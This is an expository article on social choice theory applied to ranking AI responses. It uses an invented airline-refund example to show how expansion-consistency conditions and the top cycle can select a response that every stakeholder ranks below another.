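# Expansion consistency and unanimous preference when several stakeholders rank AI responses

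## Rankings, menus and consistency conditions

Social choice theory studies how to turn the preferences of several people into one decision. Its standard case is an election, in which voters rank candidates and a rule picks a winner or a set of tied winners. Researchers have recently applied the theory to artificial intelligence, where the candidates are the responses a language model could give to a prompt and the voters are the people with a stake in the response. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work. It starts from the premise that when people disagree about what a good response is, any procedure that trains a model on their judgements also settles the disagreement, whether or not anyone chose how to settle it.

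Two seemingly modest requirements for a rule that selects responses are that it behaves consistently when the list of candidates changes and that it never selects a response everyone ranks below some other response on the list. Some well-known rules satisfy an appealing form of the first requirement but violate the second. Explaining how this can happen requires a few definitions, most of which economists worked out between the 1950s and the 1970s.

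### One prompt and three stakeholders

Suppose a passenger asks an airline's support assistant whether she can get a refund for a cancelled flight. Three stakeholders have views about the reply: the developer that built the underlying model, the airline that deployed it, and the passenger. The model produces four candidates. Response a sets out the legal rules on refunds and refers her to the regulator. Response b offers a seat on the next flight. Response c takes her through the airline's refund form, and response d does the same but leaves out a step.

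| Stakeholder | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (developer) | a | b | c | d |
| 2 (airline) | b | c | d | a |
| 3 (passenger) | c | d | a | b |

The case is invented, but the rankings are plausible. The developer prefers the cautious answer, and the passenger wants the money. The airline would rather rebook than pay, and its last choice is to involve the regulator. Nobody gains from leaving out the step, so all three rank d directly below c.

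Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, similarly describe a deployed system as a function f that takes a user's input and the stated preferences of n stakeholders and returns an output. Their example is a chatbot that helps school students find university courses, with education authorities, parents' associations and eight institutions as the stakeholders. They leave out the company that controls the system because it decides what f is. The table counts the developer as a stakeholder, which affects whose ranking matters but does not change the mathematics.

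The candidates available at one choice form a menu, and menus of responses are much less stable than ballot papers. A model generates candidates in batches, so a second batch brings new ones. A safety filter may remove some, and an operator may later add a scripted answer. Halpern and colleagues describe the candidates for a prompt as a sample from a much larger space of possible responses, and note that the sample tends to contain many paraphrases and minor variants of the same answer. Response d is one such variant. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that a model's internal representation of text determines which responses it can distinguish, so even the number of distinct candidates can depend on the model. A rule for selecting responses must therefore work on many menus, which raises the question of how its selections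 from one menu relate to its selections from another.

### Choice functions and the Pareto condition

A choice function C assigns to every menu A a non-empty set C(A) of responses from that menu. If C(A) contains more than one response, they are tied, and something else must break the tie. The stakeholders' rankings stay fixed, and only the menu varies.

Many rules depend only on majority margins. The margin of x over y is the number of stakeholders who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. In the refund case, the margin of a over b is 1, because the developer and the passenger prefer a and the airline prefers b. The margin is also 1 for b over c, b over d, c over a, and d over a. The margin of c over d is 3, the largest possible with three stakeholders.

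A response is dominated if every stakeholder ranks the same other response on the menu above it. The only case here is c dominating d. A rule satisfies the Pareto condition if it never selects a dominated response. Bachmann and colleagues call this condition unanimity and reserve the name "Pareto efficiency" for a slightly stronger version, in which some stakeholders may be indifferent as long as at least one has a strict preference. The two versions are equivalent when rankings contain no ties.

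It is a very weak demand that a response should not be selected if every stakeholder prefers some other response. Halpern and colleagues say that a training method that violates this condition falls "below the baseline set by every standard voting rule". That is nearly right, but the top cycle, an old and much-studied rule, can also select such a response. The top cycle is the smallest group of responses whose members each beat every response outside the group by majority.

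The condition applies less often when there are more stakeholders. If each stakeholder ranked two responses by tossing a coin, three would agree one time in four, and ten would agree one time in 512. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, make the same observation about large pools of human raters and conclude that the condition matters more when there are few "voters". In their case, the voters are written principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

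### Conditions as tests of training methods

Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, now uses such conditions to assess how models learn from human judgements. The usual method fits a reward model, a learned function that gives each response a single score. Hollender and Kraiczy show that a fitted score can rank one response above another that every principle favours, even when the scoring function is more flexible than a linear one. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, start from that failure and calculate how far one must adjust a linear score to remove it.

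*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes other conditions that can serve as tests: a response that a majority ranks first should win, a response that beats every other by majority should win, and irrelevant candidates should not affect the result when this can be avoided. Definitions differ between papers in ways that matter. The condition that *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) calls Pareto efficiency requires only that a dominated response receive no more probability than the response that dominates it. A model could meet that standard and still send the passenger the form with the missing step half the time.

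Bachmann and colleagues propose measuring whether a system meets the conditions. They would record the system's output, sample other outputs it might have produced, and count how often every stakeholder prefers the alternative. They concede that the count depends on the sampling, since a better response that is never sampled can't be counted as a violation.

Some evidence suggests that models need watching here, because they resolve conflicts between people by one rule or another even when nobody has specified a rule. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026), language models made recommendations to groups whose members disagreed. When the models committed to a choice in the first experiment, GPT's choices agreed with a reference rule labelled ADD in 95.5% of cases, Qwen's in 59.2% and Claude's in 43.9%. GPT's share dropped to 55.6% in a second preference setting. These results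 show which rule a model follows on a given menu. Most of the formal work also holds the menu fixed, as Dong and colleagues remark, so the effects of changing the menu have had less attention than the Pareto condition.

### Contraction and expansion

Contraction consistency, written α, requires that if a rule selects a response from a menu, it also selects that response from every smaller menu that contains it. In symbols, if B ⊆ A, then C(A) ∩ B ⊆ C(B). For example, if the airline's assistant selects c from {a, b, c} and a filter then removes b, the assistant must still select c from {a, c}.

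*Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (Brandt and Harrenstein, 2009) gives an example of a consistency violation that most people would find odd. A diner chooses apple pie over brownies, then switches to brownies on learning that chocolate mousse is also available.

Expansion consistency, written γ, requires a rule that selects a response from each of two menus to select it from the combined menu as well: C(A) ∩ C(B) ⊆ C(A ∪ B). For example, if the rule selects c from the batches {a, c} and {b, c}, it must also select c from the merged batch {a, b, c}.

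Strong expansion consistency, written β+, goes further. If the rule's selection from a menu includes any member of a smaller menu within it, that selection must also include everything the rule selects from the smaller menu. In symbols, if B ⊆ A and C(A) ∩ B ≠ ∅, then C(B) ⊆ C(A). Suppose the rule selects both a and c from {a, c}. If b is added and the rule selects a from {a, b, c}, it must also select c, since it treated the two as equals in the smaller menu.

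Brandt and Dong (2022) note in *On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions* that β+ implies γ. Suppose a rule selects x from A and also from B. It must select something from A ∪ B, and that alternative belongs to A or B. If it belongs to A, then by β+ everything in C(A), including x, belongs to C(A ∪ B). If it belongs to B, the same reasoning applies with C(B).

The reverse implication fails. A counterexample is the rule that selects both responses from {a, b}, only a from {a, c}, only c from {b, c}, and only a from {a, b, c}. This rule satisfies γ because a is the only response selected from two different pairs, and it is also selected from {a, b, c}. The rule violates β+ because it selects both a and b from {a, b} but selects a without b from the full menu.

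### Choosing by a fixed relation

Together, these conditions describe an agent who picks what is best by some standard. The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1971 that a choice function satisfies both α and γ exactly when, for some fixed preference relation, it selects from every menu the responses to which nothing on the menu is preferred. Economists call such a function rationalisable.

α and γ are enough to ensure that the rule selects x from a menu A exactly when nothing in A is preferred to x, where y is preferred to x if the rule selects only y from {x, y}. If the rule selects x from A, then by α (contraction) it selects x from every pair {x, y} in A, so nothing in A is preferred to x. Conversely, if nothing in A is preferred to x, the rule selects x from each of these pairs, so by repeated use of γ (expansion) it selects x from their union, which is A.

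The relation need not be a ranking. In the rule that violated β+ above, a is preferred to c and c to b, but a and b are tied. In a ranking, a would also be above b. To obtain a ranking, possibly with ties, one has to replace γ with β+. Brandt and Dong credit this result to Bordes (1976) and trace an equivalent characterisation to Kenneth Arrow's work of 1959. Arrow used a single condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, under which C(A) ∩ B = C(B) whenever C(A) contains anything from a smaller menu B. This axiom combines α and β+, since α gives one inclusion in that equation and β+ gives the other.

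The expansion conditions matter only when a rule allows ties. Sen's theorem, as stated in *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (Holliday, Norman and colleagues, 2022), also covers rules that always select exactly one option. For such a rule, α alone guarantees a strict ranking.

Sen himself later argued against imposing conditions of this kind on rational choice. A modest guest who declines the largest slice of cake may take a slice when a larger one is on the plate, but refuse the same slice when it is the largest. Brandt and Harrenstein reply that the guest is choosing between bundles, each made up of a slice and what it leaves for the others, and that his choices are consistent once the model includes this. The reply seems adequate for AI responses as long as the stakeholders' rankings do not depend on the menu. If a passenger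 thought worse of a rebooking offer because she knew that the assistant also had a refund form available, one would have to describe the candidates more fully before applying α or γ.

### Condorcet's cycle

A group that decides by majority vote cannot always choose in the way that Sen's theorem describes. If d is removed from the table, the developer's ranking is abc, the airline's is bca and the passenger's is cab. Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each stakeholder's ranking is consistent. This cycle is associated with the Marquis de Condorcet, the eighteenth-century French mathematician.

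Any rule that follows the majority when only two responses are available must still select something from {a, b, c}. If it selects a, then α requires it to select a from {a, c}, where the majority prefers c. Selecting b fails in the same way on {a, b}, and selecting c fails on {b, c}. So α is incompatible with majority rule on pairs, however the rule chooses from the larger menu.

Holliday and colleagues use the same three rankings to show that α fails even if the rule doesn't have to follow the majority on pairs. They require only that the rule treat all stakeholders alike, treat all responses alike, and select a single winner from any pair when the number of stakeholders is odd. On these rankings, the rule must then follow either the majority on every pair or the minority on every pair, and α fails in both cases.

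### The half that theorists kept

The cycle is the simplest of a family of negative results. The best known is Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, no procedure derives a collective ordering from individual preferences while meeting certain conditions on people's autonomy and the rationality of their preferences. An obvious response is to require only rationalisable choice instead of a full ordering. Brandt and Harrenstein report that some rules meet this requirement, but that they involve a weak kind of dictatorship or have some other serious defect.

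Researchers next examined the two conditions in Sen's theorem separately to see which one leads to impossibility results. The evidence suggests it is contraction (α). Impossibility results like Arrow's hold even under substantially weaker versions of α, whereas several reasonable rules satisfy γ. Brandt and Dong call α the "main culprit" and regard γ and even β+ as much less harmful. Holliday and colleagues list rules, including the top cycle, that satisfy γ, follow the majority on pairs, and treat all voters equally and all candidates equally.

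Expansion consistency is also attractive in itself because it rules out spoilers. If a rule selects c from a menu and c beats a newcomer head-to-head, the rule still selects c after the newcomer is added. This is an advantage for a system whose candidates arrive in batches, because a poor extra response cannot displace a good one. Holliday and colleagues prove that rules with this protection must sometimes leave ties that other rules would resolve, but many theorists have found this acceptable.

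A result of Tyson (2008) that Brandt and Dong set out makes it easier to see what else a rule gives up when it gives up α. A choice function satisfies γ exactly when it selects the best responses on each menu according to that menu's own preference relation, and any strict preference on a menu must persist when other responses are removed. The preference may still disappear when responses are added.

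All three stakeholders prefer c to d, so any sensible rule selects only c from {c, d}. Under α, such a rule cannot select d from any larger menu. If it selected d from {a, b, c, d}, for example, it would have to select d from {c, d} too. The expansion conditions do not exclude d in this way, because they only require a rule to include responses, never to leave one out. If a rule selects d from the full menu, β+ requires only that it select c as well.

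## How the top cycle selects a response that everyone ranks below another

A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response on its menu by majority, and many theorists think a rule should select it alone. The refund case has no Condorcet winner, because each of the four responses loses to at least one other. The top cycle instead selects a group of responses, which includes d, the form with the missing step, even though all three stakeholders prefer c to d.

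### Dominant sets and chains of wins

Brandt and Lederer (2021), in *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness*, call a group of responses a dominant set if each member beats every response outside the group by majority. The similar term "dominated response" refers to unanimous preference, but a dominant set requires only majorities.

Every menu has at least one dominant set, because the whole menu is dominant when nothing lies outside it. Of any two dominant sets, one contains the other. Otherwise, the first would contain some x missing from the second, and the second would contain some y missing from the first, so x and y would have to beat each other, which is impossible. Every menu therefore has a smallest dominant set, which is the top cycle.

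The other definition uses chains of responses in which each response beats or ties with the next. One response reaches another if such a chain leads from the first to the second. The top cycle consists of the responses that reach every other response on the menu.

The two definitions pick out the same responses. No response outside the smallest dominant set can reach one inside it, because some outsider in the chain would have to beat or tie with a member, and members beat all outsiders. Every member reaches the whole menu. Suppose some member x did not. Each response that x fails to reach must beat x and everything x does reach, since otherwise a chain from x could continue to it. The unreached responses would then form a dominant set without x, smaller than the smallest one, which is impossible.

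Theorists have invented this rule several times, so it is also called the Smith set, Good set and GETCHA. Brandt and Lederer say it is popular because it is easy to compute, leaves stakeholders little to gain by misreporting their rankings, and selects the same responses when unselected ones are removed. They say its main disadvantage is that it can include dominated responses, but they consider this tolerable because they expect it to happen rarely.

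### The four-response example in full

Four responses make six pairs, and the stakeholders' rankings settle each of them as follows.

| Result | Stakeholders who prefer the winner | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| a beats b | developer, passenger | 2–1 |
| b beats c | developer, airline | 2–1 |
| c beats d | all three | 3–0 |
| d beats a | airline, passenger | 2–1 |
| c beats a | airline, passenger | 2–1 |
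| b beats d | developer, airline | 2–1 |

The first four rows form a cycle that runs from a to b, c, d and back to a. From d, the cycle leads to a in one step, b in two and c in three, so d reaches every other response and belongs to the top cycle. The same holds for a, b and c, so the rule selects the whole menu.

Dominant sets give the same result, because the only dominant set is the full menu. A dominant set must include every response that beats one of its members. If it contains c, it must also contain b, which beats c, then a, which beats b, and then d, which beats a. Since c beats d, starting from any other response also brings in the whole menu.

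The problem arises because the chain from d to c joins majorities with different members. The airline and the passenger prefer d to a, the developer and the passenger prefer a to b, and the developer and the airline prefer b to c. Each stakeholder belongs to two of these majorities and is outvoted in the third. Chaining comparisons is sound within one consistent ranking, where someone who prefers d to a, a to b and b to c must prefer d to c. Here no stakeholder holds all three preferences, and all of them prefer c to d.

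The rule also ignores the size of a majority. Brandt and Dong describe the top cycle as a procedure that deletes every majority win lying on a cycle and then selects the responses that remain undefeated. In the refund case all six wins lie on a cycle. Four belong to the long one, the win of c over a belongs to the cycle c, a, b, and the win of b over d belongs to the cycle b, d, a. The procedure therefore deletes the unanimous win of c over d along with the narrow ones, and nothing remains to count against d. (Split Cycle, a rule that deletes only the weakest wins in each cycle, keeps this one.)

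Brandt and Lederer point out that majority margins do not show which responses are dominated unless one also knows how many people voted. If two more stakeholders join the refund case, one with the ranking abcd and the other with dcba, they cancel out on every pair and all the margins stay the same. But c now beats d by four votes to one, so the Pareto condition no longer rules out d. The top cycle selects the same responses in both cases.

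Cycles like this can appear during a conversation. Suppose the assistant's first batch contains only a, c and d. Response c beats both others, so the top cycle selects c alone. The airline then adds b, the rebooking offer, which the passenger likes least. Since b beats c and loses to a, it completes the cycle, and the rule now selects all four responses, even though no stakeholder has changed their mind about c or d.

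### Does a tie count as selecting d?

The top cycle ties d with c rather than ranking it higher, but something has to break the tie before the passenger gets a reply. Brandt and Lederer mention lotteries and a chairperson's decision as common methods. An equal lottery would send her the defective form one time in four. Giving that quarter of the probability to c instead would make all three stakeholders better off.

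Brandt and Lederer do offer a partial defence. The top cycle satisfies a weaker condition called Fishburn-efficiency, which compares whole sets of tied responses before anyone breaks the tie. A selection fails this condition only if every stakeholder prefers some other set to it, and the test for preferring one set to another is strict. To prefer {a, b, c} to the full menu, a stakeholder must rank a, b and c all above d. The developer does, but the airline ranks d above a, and the passenger ranks d above both a and b, so neither counts as preferring {a, b, c}.

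This defence makes sense if the stakeholders have no idea how the tie will be broken. The airline might then fear that removing d would raise the chance of getting response a. If the assistant breaks ties by a known lottery, the airline has no reason for this fear, because one can remove d and give its probability to c without making a more likely. The defence therefore fits a deployed system poorly, since the designer chooses the tie-breaking method and can calculate its effects.

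### How strong expansion consistency brings d in

The top cycle's definition might seem to be at fault, in which case a better rule could keep its consistency and drop d. That hope fails for any rule that follows the majority on pairs and satisfies β+ (strong expansion consistency). Such a rule selects b from {b, c}, a from {a, b} and d from {a, d}. It must also select something from the full menu, and β+ then applies as follows:

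- If the selection includes c, then it includes something from {b, c}, so it must include b.
- If it includes b, then it includes something from {a, b}, so it must include a.
- If it includes a, then it includes something from {a, d}, so it must include d.

Wherever the rule starts, it ends up selecting d.

This derivation uses only the three narrow majorities, never the comparison between c and d, so the stakeholders' unanimous agreement on that pair makes no difference. The argument still works if the rule declares a tie on each of the other three pairs instead of rejecting the loser. A rule that satisfies β+ and excludes d must therefore, on at least one of {b, c}, {a, b} and {a, d}, reject outright the response that two of the three stakeholders prefer. A rule that always selects the developer's favourite does so on {a, d}. It satisfies both β+ and the Pareto condition on every menu,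 but only by ignoring everyone except the developer.

Another of Tyson's results, which Brandt and Dong also set out, explains why β+ has this effect. Under γ, each menu's preference relation need only avoid cycles of strict preference. Under β+, it must also be transitive, meaning that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. If a were strictly preferred to d on the full menu, that preference would have to persist on the pair {a, d}. The rule gives no such preference on that pair, so d must be at least as good as a on the full menu. By the same reasoning, a is at least as good as b, and b is at least as good as c. Transitivity then makes d at least as good as c.

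β+ thus forces the collective relation to chain comparisons as an individual ranking would, although different majorities stand behind the links. How much of a loss would it be to give the condition up? Dong (2021), in *Local Rationalizability and Choice Consistency*, the master's thesis that preceded the paper with Brandt, motivates it with a buyer choosing a car. If the buyer would choose some car from the smaller of two lists even when the longer one is available, the smaller list must contain strong candidates, so its best car should also be among the choices from the longer list. Dong concedes that this reasoning is more "far fetched" than the case for α or γ. The refund example bears this out. The pair {a, d} counts as strong because the rule selects a from the full menu, but a owes its place there to a win over b and loses to both c and d.

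### Bordes's theorem

The derivation also works for other menus and rankings, giving a theorem that Brandt and Dong trace to Bordes (1976). Bordes was looking for a way around Arrow's impossibility theorem. He took the choices from pairs as given and asked how a rule should extend them to larger menus. His principle that choices from large menus should depend "in a 'positive way'" on choices from pairs led him to the top cycle. In Brandt and Dong's version, the top cycle is the finest rule that satisfies β+ and follows the majority on pairs, selecting both responses when a pair is tied. "Finest" means that every other such rule selects everything the top cycle selects on every menu, and possibly more.

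Half of the proof repeats the steps above. Suppose a rule of this kind selects x from a menu that also contains y, and y beats or ties with x. The rule selects y from {x, y}, so β+ requires it to select y from the larger menu too. Anything the rule leaves out therefore loses to everything it selects, so its selection is a dominant set. Every dominant set contains the smallest one, the top cycle.

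The other half shows that the top cycle itself satisfies β+. If the top cycle selects x from a menu, and x also belongs to a smaller menu inside it, then any y the top cycle selects from the smaller menu is also selected from the larger one. This is because y reaches x by a chain within the smaller menu, and x reaches everything on the larger menu, so y does too.

By the theorem, the top cycle is the most selective rule that satisfies β+ and follows the majority on pairs. Since the top cycle selects d in the refund case, every such rule does too, so none satisfies the Pareto condition on every set of rankings.

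Bordes later also worked on dominated responses. Brandt and Lederer credit a 1979 paper of his with considering a rule that removes them before computing the top cycle. The MaRDI portal, a database of mathematical research, lists a "general Pareto condition" and conditions on choice consistency among the subjects of his *On the possibility of reasonable consistent majoritarian choice* (1983).

A top cycle can include nearly every alternative. *Majoritarian Assignment Rules* (2026) applies the rule to the allocation of objects among people, where each alternative is a complete assignment and a majority can prefer one assignment to another. With five or more people, the top cycle contains one assignment, two, all but two, all but one, or all of them. Five people and five objects allow 120 assignments, so a top cycle with more than two members has at least 118. It then excludes at most two assignments,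 even if many more could be changed to make someone better off without making anyone worse off.

### What the weaker condition allows

The usual case for expansion consistency rests on γ, which protects a good response from spoilers, but γ does not require a rule to select d from the full menu. It would do so only if the rule selected d from two smaller menus that together make up the full one, and at least one of those would have to contain c. A rule that selects only the Condorcet winner when there is one never selects d from a smaller menu containing c, because c beats everything else in {c, d} and {a, c, d}, and b beats everything else in {b, c, d}. Such a rule does select d from {a, d}, and perhaps from {a, b, d}, but neither menu contains c, so together they don't make up the full menu.

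A rule that excludes d can thus agree with the top cycle on every menu except the largest. Both rules follow the majority on pairs, and the following table compares them on menus of three or four responses.

| Menu | Majority pattern | Top cycle | A rule that excludes d |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c} | cycle | a, b, c | a, b, c |
| {a, b, d} | cycle | a, b, d | a, b, d |
| {a, c, d} | c beats both others | c | c |
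| {b, c, d} | b beats both others | b | b |
| {a, b, c, d} | cycle | a, b, c, d | a, b, c |

The last column happens to match the uncovered set, another majority rule. It violates β+ because it selects a from the full menu but only d from {a, d}. Dong uses the same pattern of majorities, with the letters rearranged, to prove that the uncovered set satisfies γ but not β+.

The rule in the last column even satisfies a condition between the two, which Brandt and Dong call γ+. It requires that when two menus merge, all the responses selected from one menu, or all those selected from the other, remain selected. The rule leaves only d out of its selection from the full menu, so γ+ could fail there only if the rule selected d from both parts. But one part must contain c, and the rule never selects d from a smaller menu containing c. On {a, b, c} and {a, b, d} the rule selects everything, so nothing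 can drop out. On {a, c, d} it selects only c, as it does from every smaller part of that menu containing c, so γ+ holds. The same argument applies to b on {b, c, d}.

Of the expansion conditions that Brandt and Dong study, only β+ requires d to be selected in this example. The others permit d, because the top cycle selects it and satisfies β+, which implies them all.

### Why it takes four responses

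No smaller example is possible with three stakeholders, or with any odd number of them, as long as their rankings contain no ties. Each pair of responses then has a majority winner. Suppose every stakeholder ranks y below x, but the top cycle still selects y. Then some chain of majority wins must lead from y to x.

The chain from y to x needs at least three steps. It cannot have one step, because y loses to x. If it had two, y would beat some response w that beats x. But everyone ranks x above y, so everyone who prefers w to x also prefers w to y. The majority for w over x would therefore also be a majority for w over y, so y could not beat w. A chain of at least three steps has at least two other responses between y and x, so the menu must contain at least four responses. In the refund case, the responses in between are a and b.

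When the menu has exactly four responses, the same reasoning determines the winner of every pair. Suppose the chain is y beats w, w beats z, and z beats x. Everyone who prefers y to w must also prefer x to w, so x beats w. Everyone who prefers z to x must also prefer z to y, so z beats y. Since x also beats y, this gives all six results, which match the first table when x is c, y is d, w is a and z is b. Any other four-response example with an odd number of stakeholders and no tied rankings has the same six winners once its responses are relabeled the same way, whatever the rankings and the size of the majorities.

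Majority ties make a smaller example possible. *Split Cycle* (2020), in which Holliday and Pacuit propose the rule of that name, includes a case with two voters whose rankings are abc and cab. Both prefer a to b, but they disagree about c, which ties with each of the others. Response b reaches c through one tie and then a through the other, so the top cycle selects all three. The proof for odd numbers of voters does not apply here because c only ties with a, and a response can tie with a without beating b.

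This smaller case depends on counting ties as links in a chain. The Schwartz set, a variant of the top cycle, counts only outright wins. It excludes a response if another reaches it by a chain of such wins and no chain leads back. With the rankings abc and cab, it selects a and c and leaves out b. The variant makes no difference in the refund case, where no pair is tied and so every link in the chain from d to c is an outright win.

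## Versions of the example with other numbers of stakeholders and responses

The refund case has three stakeholders, four responses and one dominated response. The same problem occurs with any number of dominated responses, with two or more stakeholders, and with options that vary by degrees.

### Several dominated responses

Suppose the model produces k faulty versions of the refund form instead of one. Response d1 leaves out one step, d2 leaves out two, and so on up to dk. All three stakeholders rank the faulty forms in that order, directly below c.

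| Stakeholder | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 (developer) | a, b, c, d1, …, dk |
| 2 (airline) | b, c, d1, …, dk, a |
| 3 (passenger) | c, d1, …, dk, a, b |

The airline and the passenger both prefer each faulty form to a, so each one beats a by two votes to one. As before, a beats b and b beats c, so every faulty form reaches c in three steps, and the top cycle selects all k + 3 responses. All three stakeholders rank the worst faulty form, dk, below k other responses (c and the k − 1 less faulty forms). If an equal lottery breaks the tie, the passenger gets a faulty form with probability k/(k + 3), which is 1/4 when k is 1 and 7/10 when k is 7.

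The rankings are Condorcet's cycle on a, b and c, with c replaced by a block of responses that everyone ranks next to one another. The same replacement works in any cycle. If c belongs to a top cycle with at least two members, it beats or ties with some other member w, and w reaches c. A variant that everyone ranks directly below c compares with w exactly as c does, so it reaches c through w and is also in the top cycle. This matters for language models because their candidate responses include many minor variants of the same answer.

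A selected response can only be so bad, because it must beat or tie with another response in the top cycle. If a form left out so many steps that the passenger would rather write to the regulator, it would lose to a as well as to b, c and the less faulty forms, so the top cycle would exclude it.

### More stakeholders and larger majorities

Each row of the table can represent a bloc of people who share a ranking. The chain from d to c holds as long as no bloc contains more than half of the group, because any two blocs then have at least half the votes. For example, five stakeholders could form blocs of two, two and one. Four could form blocs of two, one and one, which makes one link a 2–2 tie, but the top cycle counts ties as links. Copying all three stakeholders a thousand times also leaves the selection unchanged. Brandt and Lederer call this property homogeneity and say that all the rules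 theorists usually study have it.

These majorities are fairly narrow, but other rankings show that counting only very large majorities does not always exclude d. In these rankings, n stakeholders rank n + 1 responses, called x1 to xn and d. Stakeholder i ranks xi to xn first, in order, then d, then x1 to x(i−1). With three stakeholders this is the refund case, where x1, x2 and x3 are a, b and c. With five, the rankings are as follows.

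| Stakeholder | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | x1, x2, x3, x4, x5, d |
| 2 | x2, x3, x4, x5, d, x1 |
| 3 | x3, x4, x5, d, x1, x2 |
| 4 | x4, x5, d, x1, x2, x3 |
| 5 | x5, d, x1, x2, x3, x4 |

All five stakeholders rank d directly below x5, but d beats x1 by four votes to one, with only stakeholder 1 disagreeing. x1 beats x2 by the same margin, with only stakeholder 2 disagreeing, and so on down to x4 and x5. With n stakeholders, each response in the chain from d to xn beats the next by n − 1 votes to one, so ten stakeholders give majorities of nine to one.

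The derivation from β+ (strong expansion consistency) also works here and requires only these near-unanimous pairs. If a rule satisfies β+ and excludes d, then on at least one of these pairs it must reject outright the response that all but one of the stakeholders prefer.

No smaller menu allows a chain with majorities this large. Everyone prefers xn to d, so nobody with a consistent ranking can agree with every link in a chain from d to xn. If only one person objects to each link, the chain needs n links, and so n + 1 responses, for each of the n people to object to at least one. More generally, if each link has a share s of the votes, the chain needs at least 1/(1 − s) links. A menu of four responses therefore allows majorities of at most two-thirds, and nine-tenths majorities require eleven responses.

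A rule cannot protect a four-response menu just by ignoring majorities of two-thirds or less, because a choice function must select something from every pair. If neither response reaches the threshold, the natural course is to select both, and under β+ a tie works as a link in both directions. Brandt and Dong prove their version of Bordes's theorem for any way of choosing from pairs, so it covers rules with thresholds. Raising the threshold turns wins into ties, which adds links and removes none. If the refund case required three votes out of three, every pair except c and d would be tied, and d would reach c in only two steps, through a.

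### Two stakeholders, and ties whenever people disagree

If ties count as links, two stakeholders and three responses are enough, as in Holliday and Pacuit's two-voter example. The refund case has the same pattern if only the developer and the airline have a say and the airline withdraws b, the rebooking offer. The developer then ranks the responses a, c, d, and the airline ranks them c, d, a. Since a ties with both c and d, d reaches c through a, and the top cycle selects d.

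The example extends to a group of any size if the rule selects both responses from a pair whenever the stakeholders disagree, and only the preferred one when they are unanimous. Suppose one stakeholder ranks the responses a, c, d from best to worst, and everyone else ranks them c, d, a. The rule selects both responses from {a, c} and both from {a, d}. If it selects c from the full menu, β+ requires it to select a as well, and if it selects a, β+ requires it to select d. It therefore selects d, although everyone prefers c to d.

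With the same rankings and three or more stakeholders, majority rule selects only c. In a group of ten, for example, nine people prefer c to a and all ten prefer c to d, so c is the Condorcet winner and the only response in the ordinary top cycle. The cautious rule never overrules even one stakeholder's preference between two responses, but it selects a response that everyone ranks below c.

On larger menus, the top cycle built from these cautious choices excludes very little. It excludes a response only if the menu divides into an upper and a lower group, the response is in the lower group, and every stakeholder prefers everything in the upper group to everything in the lower. Intermediate thresholds have the same problem. If the stakeholders split as evenly as possible between the rankings a, c, d and c, d, a, neither side reaches any threshold above a bare majority, and the same two ties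 bring d into the top cycle.

### Options that vary by degrees

So far every menu has been a short list. But the compensation or legal detail in a reply to the passenger can vary by small amounts, so the possible replies can be treated as points in a space. The usual assumptions, which Miller (2014) sets out in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, are that each voter has an ideal point and, in the simplest version, prefers whichever of two options is closer to it. Theorists call such preferences Euclidean.

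The refund case can be represented in a plane under these assumptions. The passenger's ideal point is at (0, 0), the developer's is at (6, 0) and the airline's is at (0, 6). The four responses are at the positions below. The entries are squared distances, so lower numbers are better.

| Stakeholder | a at (4, −3) | b at (4, 4) | c at (1, 1) | d at (−3, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 13 | 20 | 26 | 90 |
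| Airline | 97 | 20 | 26 | 90 |
| Passenger | 25 | 32 | 2 | 18 |

Reading across each row gives exactly the original rankings. Any set of rankings can be represented this way in a space with enough dimensions. According to *The Condorcet Dimension of Metric Spaces* (2024), it is always enough to have as many dimensions as stakeholders, or one fewer than the number of responses. Both figures are three here, but two dimensions are sufficient.

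The picture also shows where the chain comes from. Reflecting an option in the line through two stakeholders' ideal points leaves its distance from both unchanged. An option just short of the reflection is closer to both, so both vote for it. Reflecting c in the line between the developer and the airline gives (5, 5), and b lies short of that. Reflecting b in the line between the passenger and the developer gives (4, −4), and a lies short of that. Reflecting a in the line between the passenger and the airline gives (−4, −3), and d lies short of that. Each step benefits two stakeholders, but all of them are worse off at d than at c.

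### McKelvey's theorem

The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed that chains of this kind can lead almost anywhere. As Miller describes the theorem of McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, it assumes:

- that the options fill a space of two or more dimensions;
- that voters have Euclidean preferences;
- that a simple majority decides each pair; and
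- that every option loses to at least one other.

Under these assumptions, every option reaches every other by a chain of majority wins, so the top cycle is the entire space.

The last assumption almost always holds. With an odd number of stakeholders at different ideal points, an option can be unbeaten only if it is one stakeholder's ideal point and the others can be paired so that it lies on the straight line segment between each pair's ideal points. For three stakeholders, this means that all three ideal points must lie on one line.

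Miller's account of the proof uses median lines, which have no more than half of the ideal points on either side. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line. If the yolk has radius r, an option beats every other option that is more than 2r farther from the yolk's centre. Every option also loses to some option farther out.

These two facts are enough to connect any two options x and y. Some option farther out than x beats x, a still more distant one beats that, and the chain continues until an option lies more than 2r farther from the centre than y. Then y beats that last option, so y reaches x through the chain, however poor y may be. In the refund case, the yolk is the circle inscribed in the triangle of ideal points, with a radius of about 1.8. The options c, b, a and d lie about 1.1, 3.2, 5.3 and 6.7 from its centre.

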